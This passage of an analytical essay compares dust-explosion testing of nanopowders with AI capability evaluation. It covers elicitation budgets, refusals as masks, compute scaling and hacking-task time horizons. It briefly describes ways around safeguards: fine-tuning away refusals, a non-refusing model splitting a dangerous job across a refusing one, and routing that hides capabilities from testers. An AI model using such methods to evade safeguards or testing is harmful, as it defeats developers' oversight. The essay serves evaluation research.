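| 200 nm | 9.5 bar | 2,480 bar per second |
| 100 nm | 8.2 bar | 1,340 bar per second |

Metal powders explode more violently as their particles shrink to around 1 µm, then less violently as they shrink further. At 100 nm the pressure rises more slowly than it does at 7 µm. In *Course of Explosion Behaviour of Metallic Powders*, Krietsch, Vignes and colleagues reviewed the literature on aluminium, magnesium, titanium, iron and zinc, added new tests, and found such a critical size for all five. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported compatible results in *Fire and explosion properties of nanopowders*. The nanopowder explosions were broadly similar to those of micrometre powders, though some of the nanopowders ignited from weaker sparks.

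There are several reasons why severity stops rising, and nobody seems to have worked out how much each contributes.

Part of the explanation is that the oxygen in a closed vessel limits how much metal can burn there, even though finer metal can use up the oxygen faster. Cashdollar and Zlochower saw the pressure level off at high dust concentrations because of this limit.

Reducing particle size also speeds up burning less when the particles are already very small. A large particle's burning time is limited by how fast oxygen diffuses to it through the gas, and is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter, so halving the diameter makes it burn about four times as fast. Below about 1 or 2 µm, according to *Ignition and explosion of nanopowders*, burning time is limited by the rate of the chemical reaction instead. It is then roughly proportional to the diameter, so halving the diameter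 makes the particle burn only about twice as fast.

Clumping may explain some of the fall in severity, which neither of these explains. BAM (2021) reports that nothing can prevent nanoparticles from sticking together at the concentrations a dust explosion needs. In an extreme case, when Krietsch and colleagues blew the 18 nm aluminium through the air, it travelled in clumps with a median size of 7.8 µm, more than 400 times the width of a particle. Even ultrasound in a liquid only reduced the clumps to 0.8 µm. The powder had 23.5 m² of surface per gram, less than a fifth of what separate 18 nm spheres would have. They could not ignite the powder at all in the glass-like tube where they measured flame speeds, partly because the clumps kept it from forming a proper cloud.

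But the clumps are porous, and the blast of air that disperses the powder breaks some of them up. Even so, BAM found that the explosions were not significantly more severe than those of micrometre powders, so clumping probably doesn't fully explain the result.

The oxide coating also leaves a smaller share of metal to burn in a small particle. With a coating 3 nm thick, a particle 1 µm across is 98% metal by volume, while one 35 nm across is 57% metal.

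The review of five metals emphasizes how heat travels through the flame to unignited dust. *Ignition and explosion of nanopowders* reports that high-speed film showed a narrower zone of warmed dust ahead of the flame for some nanopowders, perhaps because a dense cloud of tiny aluminium particles absorbs the flame's radiation before it travels far.

A nanopowder with a lower peak can still be dangerous, because a much smaller spill can produce the worst case. In tests by Dastidar and colleagues, titanium nanopowder reached roughly its fastest pressure rise at 125 grams per cubic metre of air, whereas micrometre titanium needed about 1,500.

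### How the test can change the answer

In a standard explosion test, a reactive powder has many chances to change before anyone measures it. The technician weighs it in air, loads it into a small container and pressurises the container with more air. A valve opens, the powder shoots into a 20-litre steel sphere, and the igniters go off a fraction of a second later. The igniters have about as much energy as a book of 20 matches (Turkevich, 2024, *When Nanoparticles Blow Up*).

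In 2013 Krietsch and colleagues suspected that this procedure understated the hazard, because nanoparticles could oxidise while waiting to be tested and become less reactive than the powder in the factory. They built the apparatus into two connected gloveboxes filled with nitrogen and put the powder directly into the sphere, where it met oxygen only about 60 milliseconds before ignition. They first checked the new set-up on two ordinary dusts, lignite and maize starch, and got nearly the same results as with the standard method.

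Brief exposure to air did not make most of the tested powders less reactive. In the 2014 tests, zinc that had spent 15 or 30 minutes in air exploded as strongly as fresh zinc, possibly slightly more so. Titanium that had spent several days in air had clearly taken up some oxygen, but when the researchers heated it, it released heat in much the same way as a fresh sample. Iron was less reactive after 30 minutes in air, and even less so after several days. DGUV's *Fire and explosion hazards during handling and use of nano dusts*, a summary by the German accident insurers who paid for the work, concludes that the standard methods are suitable down to the particle sizes in the project. Krietsch and colleagues still recommend keeping nanopowders away from air until the test.

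The aluminium already had its manufacturer's protective coating when it arrived at BAM, which weakens this conclusion in a way the nitrogen boxes can't fix. The powder was 9% oxide by mass. Spread over its measured surface, that oxide would form a layer between 1 and 2 nm thick, several times the thickness needed to prevent self-ignition according to the single-particle calculations. The most important exposure therefore happened before the powder reached the laboratory, and the "no" for aluminium in BAM's table applies to coated aluminium.

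The most reactive powders had a different problem: they ignited too early. In the nitrogen apparatus, iron ignited as soon as the gas containing oxygen entered the sphere, before the igniters fired and while the pressure was still below atmospheric. The researchers had to stop at a concentration of 250 grams per cubic metre because the explosions were damaging the valve. In 2014 both iron and titanium ignited early with the standard and modified methods, so the table has no pressure figures for them. The pressure column alone therefore makes aluminium look like the worst of the five powders, even though iron and titanium ignite on their own.

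Early ignition can also produce a plausible reading that is too low, which is harder to notice than a missing one. *Some Key Considerations when Evaluating Explosion Severity of Nanopowders* (Santandrea, Vignes and colleagues, 2019) describes this happening with aluminium powder, which caught fire in the storage container at concentrations above 500 grams per cubic metre. The pressure sensors were in the sphere, so they did not record that part of the explosion, and less metal was left to burn where they could measure it. When the researchers used nitrogen instead of air to blow the powder in, the early ignition stopped and the measured severity rose. This effect could explain some of the apparent decline in severity at small particle sizes.

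Tests can also make a powder look more explosive than it is. Santandrea and colleagues found that dried nanocellulose, a powder made from plant fibre, ignites from a spark of 5 millijoules. The standard igniters release 10,000 joules, two million times as much, and at low dust concentrations they produce part of the pressure in the sphere.

An oxide coating can make a powder pass a test without making it inert. Turkevich, who works at NIOSH, warns that coated metal nanopowders may not appear explosive at first but then explode violently during transport or processing, because friction heats the particles. *Gravimetric investigation of passivation of compact samples made of nickel pyrophoric nanopowders* reports a similar result on a small scale. After controlled exposure to air, the nickel no longer ignited by itself, but it still burned through when the researchers lit it with a hot source.

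### What premise 1 can claim

Few laboratories have tested more than a handful of nanopowders, almost all of them metals, and the samples differ in coating and size between laboratories. Turkevich writes that very little is known about how explosive any material becomes at the nanoscale. The carbon nanomaterials that NIOSH tested, including nanotubes and graphene, were only weakly explosive, about as much as cotton or wood dust, and particle size did not affect the severity of the explosions.

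Several metals that do not ignite in air as solid pieces, including iron, titanium, copper and nickel, can ignite as fine powders. Whether a particular powder ignites depends on the metal, the size and coating of its particles, and what has happened to the powder since it was made.

Copper is the best example for the stronger wording, "nor even combustible". Copper dust with 30 µm grains would not burn even with a strong igniter, but one 25 nm sample caught fire when someone opened the container. Other copper nanopowders did not self-ignite, including one that was probably finer. Because of results like these, Cashdollar and Zlochower advise factories to test dust of the size found in the plant rather than extrapolate from tests of the same material at another size.

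## What a form of an AI model is, and what it means to have a capability

The tested form of an AI model takes more detail to specify than that of a powder, because people can change what a model does without changing its weights. Test results are also harder to interpret. A powder either ignites within five minutes or doesn't, but when a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, a safeguard may have stopped it, or the evaluator may have written a poor prompt.

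### Four kinds of alteration

Some alterations leave the weights unchanged and change the model's surroundings, such as the prompt, the tools, or the computing power it may use on each question. Removing a content filter is also an alteration of this kind. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to find the fault in a program by reading it, then give the same model a command line so that it can run the program and see where it crashes.

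Other alterations change the weights without new training data. A common one is quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Mistral-Small, the base model mentioned at the start, has 24 billion weights. At 16 bits each they take up 48 gigabytes, and at 4 bits each they take up 12, which fits on a single high-end graphics card for gamers. Nearly every number in the compressed copy differs a little from the original, but nobody has taught the model anything. (Some methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the numbers, so the boundary isn't perfectly clean.)

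Further training changes the weights and also introduces outside data. For example, someone might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a few hundred compliant answers so that it stops refusing requests.

Finally, people can use several models together. Suppose a strong model refuses dangerous requests and a weak one doesn't. The weak model could split a dangerous job into harmless-looking questions, send them to the strong model and assemble the answers. Neither model has changed, and both might pass safety tests when tested separately.

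In practice people mix these. The same person may compress a model, fine-tune it and then give it tools.

### Capability within a budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a certain set of tasks. An elicitation method e is any way of getting the model to perform: a prompt, a tool, a round of fine-tuning, or some combination. Let s(e) be the share of the tasks that the model completes with that method. The model's capability at a budget B is then

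C(B) = the highest s(e) among all permitted methods that cost at most B

and if the evaluator used the method e₀, the elicitation gap is

gap(B) = C(B) − s(e₀)

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented.

| Elicitation method | Cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question to the default deployment (the evaluator's method) | $100 | 20% |
| Prompt with worked examples | $500 | 35% |
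| The same prompt, plus tools and more computing time | $4,000 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals, plus tools | $9,000 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of solutions by experts | $400,000 | 90% |

With a budget of $1,000, the capability is 35% and the gap is 15 percentage points. With $10,000, the capability is 70% and the gap is 50 points. But if the developer offers the model only as a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the methods in the two fine-tuning rows aren't permitted, and the capability with $10,000 is only 50%.

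Suppose a score of 60% would worry the developer. "The model cannot do this" is then true if the user is a customer with $10,000, but not if the user also has a copy of the weights. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget and the permitted alterations.

The definition needs to include a budget, because with unlimited money someone could train any set of weights until nothing of the original was left. Every large model would then have every capability that any model of its size could have. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a milder version of this point, that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear place to stop.

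The usual answer is to match the budget to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice calls for elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar rule from one developer's framework, but criticizes it for not stating what resources it assumes those people have. That omission is serious if the test result can move from 35% to 70% with the budget. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers using more effort than an attacker would, finds this probably too conservative, and leaves the right amount as an open question.

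C(B) is also a maximum over methods, most of which nobody has tried, so the evaluator in the example knows only that the capability is at least 20%. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, published guidelines for estimating the full capability without doing all the work needed to elicit it. Evaluators do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures into two kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy, general fix, as when a bug in the testing software cuts off the instructions, and evaluators either fix them or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix and count as failures if a good-faith effort doesn't remove them. METR describes these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected.

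Tests can also overestimate a capability. If someone tries a hundred prompts on a small test and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. METR therefore has evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and take the score from another.

Luck raises a more basic difficulty. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It could in principle write any text, but nobody would credit it with the ability to do so. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring the probability of success to exceed a threshold. A budget can also exclude many of them. If UNIFORM chooses among 50,000 tokens, it needs about 10⁹⁴ attempts on average to produce a particular answer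 of 20 tokens, which is more than any realistic budget allows.

### Claims that leave the conditions out

Published claims about what AI can't do often omit these conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about particular models. Among full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclose whether it was on.

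Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case. Researchers test the small model GPT-4o mini with a bare question and no reasoning mode, tools or web search. They conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Nobody has lied, but both claims leave out the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor add that a better test might have found the same failure.

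Small shortcomings in a test can compound. If each of nine set-up choices reduces the model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, 63% is left. At 10% each, 39% is left. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is a simplification, because one choice can make up for another.

A claim that a model is unable to do something needs stronger evidence when safety depends on it than when it appears in a paper's abstract. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which describes how a developer could argue that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, calls for the elicitation to be documented, with transcripts, and independently reviewed. Even when the evaluator fine-tunes the model, some doubt remains, because an attacker with better demonstrations to train it on might get better performance.

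### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, found a neat formal difference between them. More of a capability always helps, or at least never hurts. The standard formula for the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

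where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the steepness of the change from failure to success. P rises with θ and passes one half where ability equals difficulty.

A propensity can be too strong or too weak. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

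P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. As b₂ goes to infinity, no amount of the propensity is too much, and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

Prompts can change a model's propensities a lot. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends measuring a propensity by using system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to push the model along a scale from −3 to +3. So a propensity measured under one system prompt may not hold under another. Capability as defined above is more stable, because the search for the best method already includes trying different prompts.

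A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent harmful output. Content filters operate outside the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights to alter a propensity, so a trained refusal is both a safeguard and a propensity. A test that marks refusals as wrong answers confuses capability with propensity and safeguards, which is one of the faults Romero-Alvarado and colleagues find in existing evaluations. METR classes refusals on ethical grounds as spurious failures, because a little fine-tuning is likely to remove them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among the field's open questions the general problem of telling whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or despite having it.

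This matters for both configurations in the original claim, though in opposite ways. Suppose a base model and a chatbot made from it have both learned enough to answer a hazardous chemistry question. If asked the question plainly, the base model may just continue with more exam questions, while the chatbot replies that it can't help, so both score zero.

A tester needs to give the base model a prompt with several solved questions, which makes an answer the likely continuation, or some training in following instructions. With the chatbot, the tester needs to get past its refusals. A developer who tests the base model to avoid refusals may therefore still miss the hazard. It is usually more informative to test a version that follows instructions, has tools and doesn't refuse, which may be neither the base model nor anything the developer sells. METR's minimum for a serious test includes fine-tuning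 for instruction following and tool use.

It follows that neither configuration is reliably the block of iron or reliably the powder.

### Fragile glass

A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because fragility seems to depend on what would happen if the glass were struck. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, and fragility is their standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest theory is that an object has a disposition if it would react in a certain way under certain conditions. Pyrophoricity fits this pattern unusually well, since the United Nations definition specifies both the condition, contact with air, and the reaction, ignition.

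The theory has well-known counterexamples. If the glass were packed in foam, it would not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. The foam is a mask, which blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. A fink changes the disposition itself, just when it would show. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts off the current whenever something is about to touch the wire. The wire is live, but it would not conduct if anyone touched it.

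A content filter is a mask in this sense, and Harding and Sharadin compare it to bubble wrap around a vase. A service that switches to a weaker model whenever someone asks about pathogens would be a fink. Testers who asked about pathogens would see only the weaker model's answers, and might conclude that the stronger model couldn't answer such questions.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is fragile. They say it is no longer disposed to break when struck, only disposed to break when struck without the packing. One objection is that an exact copy of the glass without the packing would plainly be fragile, and it seems odd for two identical glasses to differ in fragility. David Lewis held that dispositions depend only on what the object itself is like, although his own treatment of masks is hard to reconcile with this view.

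Anyone who has the weights file can copy it and run the copy without the filter, whereas the exact copy of the glass is only a thought experiment. So for questions about hazard, it makes more sense to ascribe the capability to the weights, whoever is right about glass. It is still true that the filtered service lacks the capability, but the service is a different object from the weights.

When two models split a dangerous job between them, it is harder to say what the hazard belongs to. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. One could ascribe the disposition to the disc, to Lewis or to the two as a system, and in simple cases it doesn't matter which. For the two models it matters a good deal, because it affects who ought to have tested what. The natural answer is that the hazard belongs to the pair.

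Because refusal training is part of the weights, it raises the further question of whether something inside an object can mask that object's own disposition. *On Dispositional Masks* reports that Randolph Clarke and Simon Kittle think it can, while Choi disagrees. Tempering changes glass itself, and nobody would say that a tempered pane is still fragile underneath. If refusal training is like foam around glass, the hazard remains, but if it is like tempering, the hazard is gone. In practice, the two differ in what it takes to undo them, since a person can remove foam with scissors but needs a furnace to reverse tempering. The definition with a budget can account for this difference without settling the metaphysics.

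### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin adapt the simple theory of dispositions to models. Roughly, they count a model as able to do X if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (such as prompts and sampling settings) under which the model reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

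The proposed test for whether a model is "trying" is behavioural and does not imply that the model has a mind. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question is also answers 23 + 34 correctly, but its answer doesn't change with the numbers, so this success is no evidence that it can add. The same test detects models that have memorised a benchmark.

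Refusal training usually rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most abilities, this changes how often the model tries but not whether it succeeds when it tries.

They raise the most awkward objection themselves. If refusal training were so good that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, it would seem right to say that the model can't produce it. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and in that case, on their account, it can. Their evaluation procedure would also have nothing to score, because it discards every output in which the model wasn't trying.

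Their possible repair, borrowed from work on human abilities, is to require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model. For a text model, this means having some real probability of producing the text. The repair gives the right answer for perfect refusals, but it also makes ability depend on the smallest probability that counts. Suppose a model produces a usable answer once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes 30,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one, and if they can recognise it, the answer was available to them. So the repair seems to need something like a budget as well.

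Under the budget-relative definition, whether the perfect refuser has a capability depends on how much it would cost to undo its refusal training. If fine-tuning can do this for $200, the model has the capability at any budget above that, for anyone who has the weights. But the definition is less informative about the model as it stands, because it counts what the model does after someone has changed it. Harding and Sharadin regard success after very cheap fine-tuning as only indirect evidence about the original model.

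### The same model or a new one

They have to say this because they define a model as its architecture and weights, which means that fine-tuning produces a second model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one from the old weights. They don't count prompts, filters and tools as part of the model, although they would say that very complex scaffolding makes a new model.

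Under European law, by contrast, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, states that further training by the original developer never makes a new model. A philosopher could therefore count a fine-tuned model as new when a regulator does not. Compute is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), mentions fine-tuning that quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

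Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, premise 3 fails for any alteration to the weights, because an altered model would never be the same model in another form. The worry behind the argument would remain, but it would be about new models that people can easily make from a tested one. It is simpler to count anything made by altering the tested weights as a form of the tested model, and to treat what the alteration added as a separate question.

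A compressed copy of a model is easy to classify as another form of the same model, because it is made from the tested weights and compression adds no knowledge. The strict rule counts it as a new model because nearly all its weights are different, but that seems a poor reason to treat it as unrelated to the original. Of all the ways to alter weights, compression is the closest to grinding a material into powder.

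A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, a process called distillation, is a new model. It contains none of the larger model's weights and may have a different architecture. Often the smaller model already existed, and the result is an altered form of it. Much of its behaviour may still come from the larger model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. A hazard in the smaller model is not one that the larger model's test missed, because that test covered only the larger model.

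The hardest case is a model fine-tuned on a subject it had never seen. It is the same model by descent, since its weights are the old ones with small changes, but its new ability came at least partly from the data. This is more like mixing magnesium into iron powder than like grinding the iron finer. The case would satisfy premise 4 as worded, because an altered form is more hazardous than the tested one. But the comparison with iron would not support the premise here, because grinding adds almost none of the energy that the powder releases.

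In such a case, the budget has to include the cost of the data. Collecting thousands of expert solutions may cost far more than the training run, as in the last row of the invented table. Also, a person who already has a complete set of instructions for something dangerous doesn't need a model to provide them. In practice, though, a model that has never been trained on a particular subject has usually been trained on related ones, and may need only a few examples to put together what it has already learned.

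## How results change when the weights stay the same

When a model's score rises without a change to its weights, the gain is easier to interpret than one after fine-tuning, because new training data can't have supplied the ability. A prompt or web search can still bring in outside information. The best measurements of this kind show how scores change with computing time. Comparisons that change only the prompt, tools or agent software are harder to find.

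### Prompts, tools and agent software

Researchers have known for years that a model's results can change while its weights stay the same. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompting and tool use, raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Gringras and Salahshoor use a 2024 term from the evaluation group Apollo Research, the "evals gap", for the difference between what a model can do and what it does for a naive tester. They also cite Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), who found that the ranking of the best models on mathematical reasoning could change with the prompt format, the random seed and even the hardware.

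Agent software runs a model in a loop. It gives the model a task, runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts it for the next step. On a long task, the history soon becomes longer than the model can take in at once. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier steps and continues from the summary. Without something like this, a larger computing budget may not help, because the run ends or the model loses track of what it has tried.

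It is hard to measure how much each of these things contributes. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to do so for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software. They started from Claude Opus 4.6, which solves 80.8% of the tasks, and removed reasoning, tools, good agent software and so on in nine steps, ending at 9.9%. As they acknowledge, four of the steps also switch to a different model, so the eightfold drop isn't due to configuration alone. The step for tools, for example, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Those four steps alone reduce the score to 29% of its starting value, and the other five are estimates from similar published comparisons. We therefore can't use this example to work out how far the score of one fixed model would fall.

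Models that evaluators judged safe one at a time can also do more in combination.

### Computing time on hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how computing time affects performance on tasks directly relevant to safety. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, tested models on private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models benefited from token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

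Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so the last few points cost more than the first. Even so, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. These costs add up for an evaluator who runs hundreds of tasks several times each, but an attacker may be interested in only one target. A budget per run that seems generous to the evaluator can therefore be less than an attacker would spend.

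The effect is easier to picture as a time horizon, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* defines as the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. On the shorter hacking tasks, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is a slight extrapolation, because AISI gives the longest task in this set as 12 hours.

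A token limit has such a large effect on the horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. An agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A human expert would take about 20 hours to break through The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI built for testing attacks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

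The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon for hacking doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

Evaluators had reason to use small budgets. Until about November 2025, according to AISI, extra budget rarely changed the results much, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models don't get stuck as early, so a limit that was adequate for one model can be too low for its successor on the same test.

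### Where more computing time adds little

These results might not carry over to other subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) checked this in a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more inference compute on five benchmarks outside hacking. They used the same simple agent software throughout, with compaction and the chance to resubmit answers.

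| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
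| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column rescales the gains on the assumption that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount. This raises the figure for TerminalBench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget seems to capture nearly all the performance this method can get from the models. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two software benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came before the usual budget ran out.

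HealthBench is the best evidence that extra computing time can fail to improve results, because scores barely changed when the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra time helps where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. That fits HealthBench, where the models had no tools, but it fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because the models also had no tools there and still gained 8.3 points without being told whether their answers were right.

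The averages don't show the large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also stress that a flat curve is evidence only about the method that produced it. Different tools might have changed the HealthBench scores.

On four of six benchmarks, some newer models used fewer output tokens than their predecessors on the tasks they could solve. With only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest hacking tasks in AISI's shorter set, so a larger budget could barely improve their results. But AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

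### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more computing time is to try again. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. It passes 50% at 35 attempts. An evaluator who tried the task five times would most likely see no successes.

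The formula assumes that attempts are independent and p stays the same. It also applies to individual tasks, not to a benchmark's average score. Suppose a model scores 2% on 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 87 of them given 100 attempts at each. But if it always solves two and lacks some fact or skill that the other 98 require, it will still solve only two after a million attempts. Both cases give the same average score, so only repeated runs on individual tasks can distinguish them.

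Someone also has to recognise the correct answer. A hacker can do this by trying each one, since the attack either gets in or doesn't. Failed attempts may set off an alarm, though, so the hacker might not get 100 tries. A person with 100 different recipes for a chemical, one of which works, has a much harder job.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much feedback affects results when a model can resubmit answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer was saved. They counted a run as a success if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, it added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without, a difference that could have been chance.

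Even the lower figures depend on someone being able to pick out the right submission afterwards. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The HealthBench score fell most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

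A large budget can be spent on one long run, in which the agent can learn from its mistakes, or on many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared the two on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster, where a computer can score every attempt. They used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 10 games out of 11.

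For independent attempts, the rating follows from a short argument. Take n attempts in one group and m in another, all from the same model. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first group contains the best one with probability n/(n + m). In the Elo system, a lead of Δ points corresponds to a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). Setting the two equal gives

Δ = 400 log₁₀(n/m)

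Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points, whatever the problem, as long as ties don't occur.

Liu and colleagues then let four commercial coding agents work for up to 100 million tokens per session. All four kept improving, and several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that on the pooled problems. At that stage, an agent would have done better to start over than to continue. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

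Strong human programmers did not slow down as the agents did. On a contest problem, the best of them overtook the agents after a few days. More computing time can therefore reveal only so much about current models, but an evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens may still have missed some of what they can do.

### What METR's tests capture and miss

METR measures time horizons too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. The new version adds tasks that would take people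 far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

METR also included work that a computer can't easily mark, and Newsroom America reports that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On work like this, the evaluator can't quickly tell whether a better prompt or a longer run has helped.

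A test also becomes uninformative once a model solves everything in it, because better tools and more time can't raise the score, and the evaluator can't see what they would add on harder work. Hacking tests are quickly reaching this point. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI has built.

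The horizons are rough because METR estimates how hard a task is from how long people take, and few people have tried some of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimates that if those human times are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

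Test results may also overstate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference probably comes from the extrapolation and some from the messiness of real projects. Either way, a long horizon on well-defined tasks is weak evidence about a hazard that requires months of judgement in a laboratory, though it is better evidence about hacking, where much of the work resembles the test tasks.

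### How often published tests use weaker models

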